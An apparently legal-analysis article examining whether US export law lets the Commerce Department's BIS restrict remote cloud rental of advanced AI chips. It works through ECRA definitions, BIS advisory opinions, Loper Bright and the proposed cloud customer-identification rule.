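# Legal authority to restrict access to AI chips and cloud computing in order to stop evasion of export controls

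## What US export law covers, and why rented computing power is a hard case

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without the government's permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on products with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022, BIS brought the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) under these controls, with China as the main target. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. Recent US government documents often use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI.

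The controls apply to chips, but a company can use a chip without possessing it. Data centers around the world rent out raw computing power over the internet, a business known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and a company in China that cannot buy the best American-designed chips may be able to rent time on them in a third country. No export statute mentions this practice, called remote access. BIS nonetheless began to restrict it in November 2026, and lawyers disagree about whether it had the authority.

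### A data center in Malaysia

Suppose that in 2024 a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners buys 1,000 H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia designs for AI work, and installs them in its data center in Malaysia. The seller needs no license. Exporters at that time needed one for more than forty destinations, but Malaysia is not on the list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). In 2025 a company based in China rents the chips. Its engineers log in from Shenzhen, upload their data and code, train a model for three months and download the result.

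Since November 2023, the license requirement has applied to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company operates (a "restricted-country company"). The regulations list the embargoed countries, including China, as Country Group D:5. BIS repeated the rule in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) summarize. If the Malaysian company had been a subsidiary of a Chinese group, the original sale would have needed a license.

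The timing also makes the case harder, because nobody had a Chinese customer in mind when the chips left for Malaysia. BIS now takes the position that its 2023 rule already covered shipments to a data center whose main remote user would be a company from a restricted country, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. On that view, a sale was already unlawful under the 2023 rule if such a customer had been arranged beforehand. Few in the industry seem to have thought so at the time. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) concluded that owners could use lawfully obtained chips for any purpose, including renting them out for AI development in China.

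No chip crosses a border when the rental starts. The Malaysian company still owns and runs the chips, and no design file or manual for them goes to China. The customer sends in its data and code and gets back a trained model. The hardware last moved a year earlier, in a sale that the rules allowed.

The case is a simplified version of a real trade. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review article, as data centers there met demand from companies in China. The article acknowledges that smugglers probably also took some of the chips into China, which is an ordinary violation and raises no question about BIS's powers.

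### Statute, regulation, license

Authority over such a deal comes from statutes, which are acts of Congress. The most important one here is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) covers it alongside the Arms Export Control Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Under a statute, an agency can write regulations, which are binding rules. BIS's regulations under ECRA are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A license from BIS permits a particular applicant to make a particular export, often on conditions.

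A change in January 2026 shows how the statute, the regulations and individual licenses fit together. ECRA lets the Commerce Secretary require licenses, and under the EAR an exporter needs one to send an advanced chip to China. BIS used to presume that it would refuse these applications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Applicants must show, among other things, that the Chinese purchaser screens its own customers and that a third party in the United States has tested the product, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS changed the regulations without any change to the statute, and each exporter still had to apply for a license.

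BIS can rewrite a regulation on its own initiative, but it cannot expand the authority Congress gave it. A rule fails if a court finds no basis for it in ECRA or another act of Congress. BIS's authority therefore depends mainly on ECRA's wording.

### What Congress counted as an export

Congress put ECRA's definitions in section 4801 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Five of them bear on the Malaysian chips:

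- An export includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner. Disclosure at home counts too: if a foreign person in the United States receives technology or source code for the item, that is an export as well.
- A reexport includes the same shipment or transmission "from a foreign country to another foreign country", and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States.
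- An in-country transfer means "a change in the end-use or end user of the item", if the change happens "within the same foreign country".
- An item means "a commodity, software, or technology".
- Technology includes information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item".

The chips are commodities, and therefore items, and shipping them to Malaysia was an export if they left from the United States. The rental is not another export, because the chips are already abroad, and it is not a reexport, because they do not leave Malaysia. The computing power itself is hard to fit under "commodity, software, or technology". Renting it does not give the customer information about how to make or use the chip, unless the operator provides much more than a login. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law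 firm WilmerHale, likewise describes remote access as the use of a chip's computing power without supply of the underlying commodities, software or technology. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR.

The rental could still be an in-country transfer, depending on the meaning of "end user" and "end-use", which section 4801 doesn't define. On a narrow reading, the end user is the Malaysian company, which owns, powers and maintains the chips and uses them to produce the service it sells, just as a laundry is the user of its washing machines even though its customers own the clothes. On a broad reading, the end use of an AI chip is computation, and a customer who decides every calculation the chip performs for three months is using it in the ordinary sense. Replacing a Malaysian customer with a Chinese one would then change the end user, or at least the end use.

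BIS now takes the broad reading. WilmerHale quotes the November 2026 rule as treating a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer that needs authorization. The statutory definition of in-country transfer gives BIS some support, more than the definitions of export and reexport do. But cloud companies gain and lose customers every day, and if each new customer is a new end user of the hardware, every cloud contract outside the United States that involves controlled equipment is potentially an in-country transfer. The drafting also counts slightly against BIS. Congress wrote that export and reexport "include" certain conduct, which usually leaves room for more of the same kind, but that in-country transfer "means" a change of end use or end user, which usually limits the term to what is listed.

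### The powers Congress handed over

Section 4812 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to American jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". The law therefore covers the Malaysian company if what it does counts as one of these activities.

The President must also control some activities that move no item at all, but this power is much narrower than the power over items. It covers only activities of United States persons that relate to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services. Renting out computing power is an activity, so the power would cover an American cloud company that rented chips to a Chinese intelligence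 agency, but not a Malaysian company that rents them to a commercial AI developer.

Congress then gave the Commerce Secretary sixteen numbered tasks in section 4813 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary must keep one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary must also prohibit unauthorized exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Licenses must be required "as appropriate", and the Secretary may impose conditions on the Americans and foreigners concerned. Other tasks cover compliance measures, obtaining information, and inspecting and seizing goods. The last, paragraph (a)(16), is a catch-all that requires the Secretary to "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", so long as it is "not otherwise prohibited by law".

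Paragraph (16) is the obvious place to look for authority to make an anti-circumvention rule, which prohibits conduct that the statute does not name but that defeats a restriction the statute allows. An action under paragraph (16) must be necessary and must carry out the subchapter, so the Secretary has to identify something else in ECRA that the action serves. Courts have differed on how strictly to apply such limits when reading similar clauses in other statutes.

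Elsewhere in section 4813, Congress required United States persons to get a license even for "the performance of services relating to" missiles, nuclear devices and similar weapons. It included no such requirement for chips. A court could infer that Congress meant to leave services around ordinary items alone, although Congress may not have thought about rented AI chips in 2018. For the opposite view, BIS can fairly cite the statement of policy in section 4811, under which the export control system should have "the flexibility to be adapted to address new threats in the future". But the same statement limits export controls to what is necessary, after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and a policy statement does not by itself give BIS any power.

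### Which chips are on the list

Each entry on the Secretary's list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, has a code. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Paragraphs whose codes end in ".z" cover products that are listed elsewhere, for example because of their encryption functions, but that also reach the limits for advanced chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule covers these categories and the associated software and technology.

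BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP). The measure starts from the peak rate at which a chip can do multiply-accumulate operations. In such an operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and AI models consist largely of this one step. BIS takes the rate in trillions per second, doubles it, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

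TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes bit length because a chip processes short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, and a maker could otherwise raise its score by quoting the speed for short numbers. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, the figure National Law Review gives. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so the thousand H100s in Malaysia have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000.

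Since November 2023 the stricter category, 3A090.a, has covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The category also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density (roughly, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with mid-range scores, such as a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92.

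BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with a larger number of small chips. Its authority to do so was not in doubt, because Congress had told the Secretary to keep the list, which includes changing what it covers. Renting raises a different question. The H100 is already on the list, but it is unclear whether the statute covers renting out access to it.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

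The H100s in Malaysia may never have been in the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. ECRA applies to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", a phrase that section 4801 does not define and that BIS has interpreted by regulation. American goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they go, and so do many foreign-made goods under BIS's foreign direct product rule. BIS claims jurisdiction over a chip if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or is made on American-designed equipment, even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* fairly calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction".

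In June 2026 the German company Robert Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for selling some $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a license. Bosch had made these goods outside the United States, and BIS based its jurisdiction on the foreign direct product rule. For advanced chips, the 2023 changes extended the same principle to sales anywhere in the world to or for a company from a restricted country.

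The chips in the Malaysian data center therefore remain under American law after the sale. The owner would need a license to ship them to Shenzhen, which would be a reexport, or to sell them to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia, which would be an in-country transfer. To control a rental, BIS must have jurisdiction over the chip and also show that somebody has exported, reexported or transferred it.

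### Acts intended to evade the controls

ECRA also provides, at 50 U.S.C. § 4819(a)(2)(G), that no person may engage in "any transaction or take any other action with intent to ..." the statute, the EAR or a license. A willful violator faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The statutory maximum civil fine is the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of machines that it had sent to Korea for assembly and then on to a Chinese company without the required license. BIS described that sum as the legal maximum.

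The words "any other action" are broad enough to cover a rental contract, but intent would be harder to prove. If the Malaysian company and its Chinese customer chose to rent because BIS had long advised that renting was outside the rules, a prosecutor would struggle to show that this was evasion rather than legal avoidance. The offense would fit well if the Chinese company had instead set up the Malaysian one as a front to buy chips that only the Chinese company would ever use, because the ownership papers would then conceal the real buyer.

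Under a neighboring paragraph, (a)(2)(E), nobody may "store, use, sell, loan" or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. This does not apply to the Malaysian case, because the shipment was lawful. If the buyer had lied about its ownership to get the chips, any later operator or customer who knew of the lie would commit an offense by using them.

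Both paragraphs make certain acts crimes, but neither grants rule-making power. A person who rents out chips openly, with no violation behind the transaction, commits none of those acts. BIS can still argue that Congress plainly cared about evasion and that a rule closing off a route for evasion "carries out" the statute. That argument relies on paragraph (16) of section 4813, so its strength depends on how a judge reads the word "necessary".

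### Who decides what the words mean

American courts must now use their independent judgment to decide whether an agency has stayed within its statutory authority. For forty years they had followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so the agency can no longer choose the meaning of a phrase like "end user" just because it is ambiguous.

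Under the Court's ruling, Congress may still give agencies discretion, either expressly or through flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". A court must decide for itself where the limits of that discretion lie, then respect the agency's choices within them. Judges may also give weight to an agency's reading of a statute, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was passed and has kept it since. BIS can expect little weight for its reading, because it spent years advising that renting out computing power was outside the EAR and then reversed its position. Its argument from delegation is stronger, since Congress told the Secretary to require licenses "as appropriate". But those licenses are for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and a court would still have to decide, without deferring to BIS, whether renting out a chip in Malaysia is any of these.

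## BIS's earlier view that renting computing power is not an export

BIS first took a position on rented computing power in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter explaining to one company how the EAR apply to the facts the company has described. BIS publishes some of these letters with identifying details removed. They are not regulations, but other companies use them as a guide. BIS issued two more letters about cloud services, in January 2011 and November 2014. All three were still on its public list, *Advisory Opinions*, in May 2026.

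### The 2009 opinion

The company that wrote to BIS in October 2008 sold computing capacity to customers who stored data or ran set programs on it. It explained that customers generally needed only open-source software to connect and that it could not see what application a customer was running. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

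In BIS's earlier view, a customer who only uses a remote computer receives no goods, software or technology, so there is no export. BIS added that a provider would be exporting if it also sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals or advice on how to use the computing power.

The company also asked whether it became the exporter of any results its customers downloaded. BIS said no, because the customer, not the provider, gets the main benefit of sending the data out. Oddly, BIS added that a customer abroad couldn't be the "exporter" either, since the EAR reserved that term for persons in the United States. BIS also said the company did not have to find out its customers' nationality. It warned, however, that a separate rule on helping foreign weapons programs could still apply to the service.

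The last question was about License Exception APP, which let exporters send certain computers abroad without a license. One condition barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from accessing the machines "either physically or computationally". BIS said the condition still applied when the owner used the computer to provide a service that was outside the EAR. It made an exception for clouds that spread each job over many machines, where nobody can tell which customer is using which system.

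Even in 2009, BIS thought it could restrict remote use of a computer by attaching a condition to the permission to export it, though it said it had no power over the service by itself. The exception for clouds was based on a practical difficulty that would hardly arise if one company rented a thousand identified H100s for three months.

In its 2009 opinion, BIS considered whether the provider ships or transmits anything, which determines whether there is an export or reexport. It did not consider whether a new customer changes the "end user" of the machine, which is the test for an in-country transfer under the definition Congress enacted in 2018. BIS can therefore argue that the opinion never addressed the theory BIS now relies on. But BIS told the company, without qualification, that the service was not subject to the EAR, so a reader had no reason to expect another part of the EAR to cover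 it.

### The opinions of 2011 and 2014

The 2011 opinion responded to a provider that asked whether it made a "deemed export" when its foreign network administrators monitored or screened technology that customers had put on its servers. A deemed export is a disclosure of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS said the provider did not make one because it was not an exporter.

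The lawyer Clif Burns criticized this reasoning in *Once More Unto the Breach* (Export Law Blog, 2011). He pointed out that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter without having exported anything, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed". That objection seems right, and it weakens the 2011 opinion more than the 2009 one, since the administrators might see a customer's controlled designs, whereas someone renting a chip does not see how it works.

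In September 2014 a company asked BIS about online stores where customers run an application on the store's server without downloading it. The company wanted to let certain foreign governments use some software with strong encryption, which could require a license to send to them. BIS answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no license was necessary if the software stayed on a server in the United States. The user sends data in and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software", though there might be an export of technology.

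BIS also said the company could send the software abroad to a non-government recipient under a license exception, to set up a storefront there. If government users then used the software remotely, "no reexport of the software would take place". This is closer to the Malaysian data center than anything in the 2009 opinion, because a controlled item leaves the United States lawfully, stays where it was sent, and is used remotely by a customer who could not have received it without a license. The principle favors the Malaysian company, though again BIS did not discuss in-country transfers.

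Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a "literalist view" of software exports. A foreign customer running a photo editor on an American server uses it as if it were on a local hard drive, apart from a slight delay. The same argument can be made about rented chips, and anyone defending BIS's new position has to argue something similar, that what matters is who uses the item, not where it is. BIS had that argument before it in 2014 and chose the literal reading.

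### Operating a machine and "use" technology

The EAR control technology for the "use" of listed items as well as the items themselves, which offered another way to cover remote access. A foreign engineer who learns to operate a controlled computer might be receiving controlled technology. The EAR define "use" as "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing". Instructions for operating an H100 would count if information about any one of these activities is enough, but not if the definition requires all six.

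BIS had not settled on an answer in 2004, though commentators often date its answer to that year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2004) found that some senior licensing officials took the word "and" to mean that all six activities had to be present. The inspectors disagreed, arguing that one person was unlikely to operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul and refurbish the same machine, so the controls would apply to almost nobody under that reading. The Defense Department's technology security office read the list as "and/or", and at the end of the review senior BIS officials agreed to change their interpretation to match.

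BIS (2004) issued a related opinion that December on sales of surplus government equipment to foreign nationals inside the United States. It advised that handing over controlled equipment is not "in and of itself" a deemed export of the technology. The opinion concerned selling equipment rather than operating it.

In March 2005 BIS asked for public comment on replacing "and" with "or". Most of the 311 comments opposed the change, and universities were especially worried that foreign students would need licenses to run laboratory equipment. BIS dropped the idea in *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006), which stated that "all six activities" must be present. BIS explained that with "or", "mere operation" of a controlled item by a foreign national could require a license, heavily burdening the public without a matching gain in security.

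BIS also explained that the control grew out of Cold War fears that engineers from the Soviet bloc would learn enough about a Western machine to copy it. Only someone with knowledge of all six activities could replicate or improve the item. In 2011 GAO, the audit office of Congress, wrote that a foreign national who has only the information needed to operate equipment has not received "use" technology. Export Law Blog applied the same reading to high-powered computers that year.

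The Shenzhen engineers in the Malaysian example learn how to log in and submit jobs, but not how to install or overhaul an H100, and nothing they see would help anyone build one. Under the 2006 reading of "use", they receive no controlled technology. BIS could amend the definition, because ECRA does not define "use", but it would face the objection it accepted in 2006, that the rule would also cover every foreign graduate student who runs a controlled instrument. A rule about technology would also not address the present concern, since a company renting chips wants the output and does not need to know how the chips work.

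### What BIS said in 2023

A commenter on the October 2022 chip controls raised the issue of cloud renting, and BIS replied in its October 2023 rule. BIS wrote that it was concerned China could use IaaS to undermine the controls and that it was still evaluating how to respond by regulation. It did not withdraw the advisory opinions or claim that the EAR already covered renting.

In the same document, BIS asked the public what "additional regulations or other requirements" might be warranted for cloud customers who develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It also asked providers how they would know that a customer was developing such a model. If BIS had thought it already had a rule against this, it would probably have asked about compliance with that rule. The new license requirement for restricted-country companies closed one route, which BIS illustrated with a Chinese cloud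 provider operating abroad, but it did not apply to a Chinese customer of a Malaysian-owned cloud.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, answered the request in January 2024. CSET (2024) assumed that BIS regarded cloud access as a service outside the EAR "without further changes". It wrote that controls based on items, end uses or end users apply only to goods, software and technology, so BIS would have to rely on its controls over American persons. It added that the United States had "no ability" to control the service if the provider was foreign and no American was involved.

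CSET advised against using even the powers it thought BIS had. It argued that few Chinese companies seemed to be training large models on foreign clouds, that restrictions would push customers to non-American providers, and that Washington would then know less about what Chinese developers were doing. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024) reported another suggestion, that reporting requirements should come before any restriction. CSET's estimate of the scale is now out of date, given the trade through Southeast Asia that followed, though CSET did expect demand to grow as the gap between chips inside and outside China widened. Its legal analysis remains more useful because it records how informed outsiders understood BIS's powers shortly before BIS changed its mind.

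### The services that ECRA does reach

ECRA covers services mainly through section 4812(a)(2), which gives the President power over the activities of United States persons. These are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. In 2018, subparagraph (F) of that section covered only "foreign military intelligence services". Congress widened it to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services" in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, enacted in December 2022.

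BIS carries out this power in section 744.6 of the EAR. Without a license, a United States person may not support:

- the weapons and chemical precursor plants that the statute names, with some variation by country;
- military-intelligence uses and users in China and certain other countries;
- the making of the most advanced chips in China and other restricted countries, and of equipment for that purpose.

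Support includes shipping items that are otherwise outside the EAR and performing a service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the activity. The standard was narrower in 2009, when the service had to "directly assist" a weapons program. Knowledge includes "awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty, so a provider can't protect itself just by avoiding conclusive proof.

Section 4812(a)(2) does not list chipmaking. BIS added it in October 2022, reasoning that such work could support the weapons and military-intelligence uses that the section does list. The 2023 rule narrowed the control to people who authorize, deliver or service the relevant items, leaving out clerical staff. A control on renting out chips for AI training could rest on the same theory, that a civilian technology supports a listed military use, but it would not reach a foreign provider with no Americans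 involved.

BIS has been slower to use the power that Congress added in December 2022. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed extending its controls on American persons to military users, military production and more intelligence users.

On 13 May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement applying its existing controls to AI training. It said a license might be required when someone knows that a model trained for a company from a restricted country will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by a military-intelligence user. This could apply to an exporter who sells chips to a foreign cloud provider with that knowledge, or to an American who supports the training. It could also apply to a provider that already has the chips, because using them for such training could be an in-country transfer. BIS also said that foreign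 companies doing this kind of work risked being added to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods.

The statement mattered to the Malaysian company only if the company knew what the model was for. It did not affect a Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant, and a provider that can't see its customers' work, like the company in the 2009 opinion, would rarely have the knowledge required. But BIS was now treating a change in what a provider does with its chips as a possible in-country transfer, an idea absent from all three advisory opinions. Here the idea rested on end uses that Congress had long singled out, and BIS did not extend it to all large-scale computing by Chinese customers until November 2026.

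### Whether naming some services excludes the rest

Opponents of a rule on remote access can argue from that list. Courts often infer that when a legislature names some members of a group, it means to exclude the others. On this argument, Congress knew how to regulate services and did not include renting out computers for commercial work. The amendment of December 2022 strengthens the inference, because Congress added security and intelligence services to the list but not computing, even though BIS had restricted advanced chips two months earlier and had publicly put cloud services outside the EAR thirteen years earlier.

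BIS has a good reply to part of this. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the inference works only when the named things form a group from which the missing one was deliberately left out. The list in section 4812(a)(2) covers Americans whose work involves no controlled item. The typical case is a consultant who advises a foreign missile program from memory. Renting out an H100 always involves a controlled item, and section 4812 has a separate paragraph for items, which also applies to foreigners. The list is therefore weak evidence of what Congress allowed BIS to do with items.

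This reply works only if the rental counts as an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer of an item, which ECRA lets BIS control. If the rental is just a service that happens to use a controlled machine, BIS must rely on the list, which includes neither a Malaysian provider nor a shopping assistant. The argument from the list is therefore weak against a rule based on in-country transfer but strong against one based on a general power over cloud services. The catch-all in section 4813(a)(16) would not help the second kind of rule much, because a judge would hesitate to read a general clause as granting a power over services that Congress granted so narrowly elsewhere.

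### What a long-held reading is worth

BIS said in 2009 that renting out computing power was outside the EAR, repeated its reasoning in 2014, and as late as 2023 was still leaving the matter to future rules. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* objects to the word "loophole" because a ban would be "a departure from a longstanding policy". The post adds that ECRA's limits on what BIS may regulate are the same as those in earlier statutes, and that BIS relied on those statutory definitions in 2009.

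Congress may have adopted BIS's view that renting computing power is not an export. In 2018 it defined an export as a shipment or transmission, in almost the same words as BIS's 2009 opinion, and did not add remote access. Courts sometimes presume that when a legislature re-enacts a law, it knows and approves of the responsible agency's interpretation.

But BIS was interpreting the EAR in its 2009 letter, not a statute. Every provision it cited is a section of those regulations. ECRA did not exist yet, and the older export statute had lapsed in 2001, so the President was keeping the regulations in force under IEEPA. BIS can argue that it was reading its own regulations, which it may amend. It can also argue that Congress is unlikely to have endorsed a letter signed by the director of one division, and that BIS ended the letter by warning that different facts "may result in different regulatory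 obligations". These points are fair, but they matter less for exports and reexports. Congress used the same idea of shipment or transmission there, so BIS's reading of the regulation carries over to the statute. BIS has no comparable history to explain for in-country transfers.

People can build a business on an opinion whatever its legal rank, and lawyers did give advice based on these letters. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) told clients that providing computing capacity is not by itself an export. After the third letter, Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014) described BIS as having reaffirmed its position, and DeButts (2014) wrote that the picture was now complete for companies selling software and storage to customers abroad. Nixon Peabody (2011) had been more careful, noting that the opinions covered "a limited range of scenarios" and left the burden of compliance on the customer.

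An agency may still change its position. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency need not prove a new policy better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The agency must explain itself more fully if people have seriously relied on the old policy. In 2020 the Court set aside the government's decision to end a program for young immigrants, partly because the government had not weighed their reliance on it. Both cases arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA largely exempts BIS, so a cloud company may be unable to use them directly.

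BIS could give reasons for changing its view. The company in the 2009 letter stored data and ran set programs, and nobody then trained models on thousands of chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each. BIS also gave notice in October 2023 that it was worried about cloud renting and might regulate it, so a company that built a data center for Chinese customers in 2024 took a known risk. A company that signed long contracts in 2015 has a stronger objection to the change. Both have a strong defense against punishment for rentals made while BIS was still advising that they were lawful.

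BIS cannot claim a power that Congress withheld, even for good reasons. Under *Loper Bright*, courts decide independently what ECRA means, and BIS's earlier reading is one piece of evidence. That reading is strong evidence that renting out a chip is neither an export nor a reexport. It is much weaker evidence on whether a new remote customer is a new end user, because BIS did not address that question in any of the three opinions.

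## The proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers under emergency powers

While BIS was still treating rented computing power as outside its export rules, the White House began to regulate cloud services under IEEPA. President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

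The order targeted foreign hackers who were renting American servers, sometimes through foreign resellers, and moving to other servers before investigators could obtain any records. IEEPA requires a declared emergency, and Trump relied on one that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

President Biden extended the plan to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. He told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used an American cloud to train a large model that could help with hacking. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule that would carry out both orders. Commerce published it on 29 January 2024, about two and a half years after the deadline in the 2021 order.

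### What providers would have had to collect

The proposal covered any American person or company that offered IaaS, including those that resold another provider's service. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to work out whether the customer and its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone with substantial control of the customer or at least 25 percent of it. From foreign customers and owners the provider would have had to collect:

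- names, addresses and the places from which they would use the service;
- for a company, the country whose law it was formed under;
- card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet details;
- email addresses and telephone numbers;
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

The provider would then have verified these identities through documents or by other means, and kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The 2021 order had also called for national identification numbers, but Commerce left them out as unduly burdensome. Providers could have designed their own checks above this minimum and would have certified them to Commerce every year. A provider with a good program against abuse could have applied for an exemption.

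American providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to drop within 30 days any reseller they knew had not fixed its failings. This would have regulated foreign companies through their contracts with American suppliers. Commerce excluded foreign subsidiaries after several commenters argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company could therefore have rented out its own servers without checking its customers, and so could the Malaysian-owned data center with its thousand H100s.

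### Reports on AI training

A provider would have had 15 days to report a covered training run after learning of it, with "knowledge" defined as in the EAR. The provider would have had to name the customer and its owners, estimate the number of computing operations, give the expected start and finish dates, and describe how the customer protected the trained model from theft. One of Commerce's examples was an American company that invests in a foreign one partly by giving it cloud credits and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.

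Commerce left the technical threshold to later interpretive rules. Until it set one, the provisional test in Executive Order 14110 covered jobs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A thousand H100s, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, would do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at full speed, less than a tenth of the threshold. The cluster would also have about a hundredth of the required capacity. Under that test, nobody would have had to report the three-month job in Malaysia, even if an American company had been the provider.

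The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supported the rule's aim but objected to it on legal grounds. Its *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* argues that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to give the government subscriber details, such as email addresses and card numbers, without a subpoena or other legal process. Congress passed that act in 1986, nine years after IEEPA, and wrote it to cover this kind of record, so a court might well have applied it over IEEPA's general power to demand reports.

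Customers could avoid the proposed rules by switching to cloud providers that the rules did not cover. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen backed the identity checks despite their limitations, but wanted BIS to persuade allies to adopt matching rules before monitoring of AI training began.

### What Commerce could have forbidden

Reporting a training run would not have stopped it. Commerce could have closed accounts only through two "special measures", both of which required evidence of malicious cyber activity. The first would have let it restrict accounts for people in a foreign country where a significant number of people offered or obtained American cloud services for such activity. The second would have let it restrict the accounts of a particular foreign person with a pattern of doing so.

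Either measure required a written determination, could take effect no sooner than 180 days later, and lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it. Commerce also had to weigh the harm to American providers' competitiveness and to legitimate business. These measures are poorly suited to export control. A Chinese company could have trained a very large model on an American cloud, been named in a report, and continued, as long as nobody found that it or its country was using the service for hacking.

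### Where the proposal stands

According to Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the training reports were meant to carry out, on the first day of his second term. The White House's early 2025 message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still listed his own 2021 order among the amendments to the cyber emergency. In June 2025 Trump limited the sanctions under that emergency to foreign persons but, according to Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations' Requirements*, left the earlier frameworks mostly intact.

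Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal, so American cloud providers have no general duty under it to identify foreign customers. Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirement under the 2021 order, though after so long it would probably want to ask for public comments again.

### Why a rental fits IEEPA's words

IEEPA's main grant of power, 50 U.S.C. § 1702, lets the President regulate or prohibit the "use" or "transfer" of, and "transactions involving", any property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest". IEEPA, unlike ECRA, does not require proof that anything crossed a border or that a machine changed its end user. A customer in Shenzhen who rents chips pays to use property, and has an interest at least in the contract.

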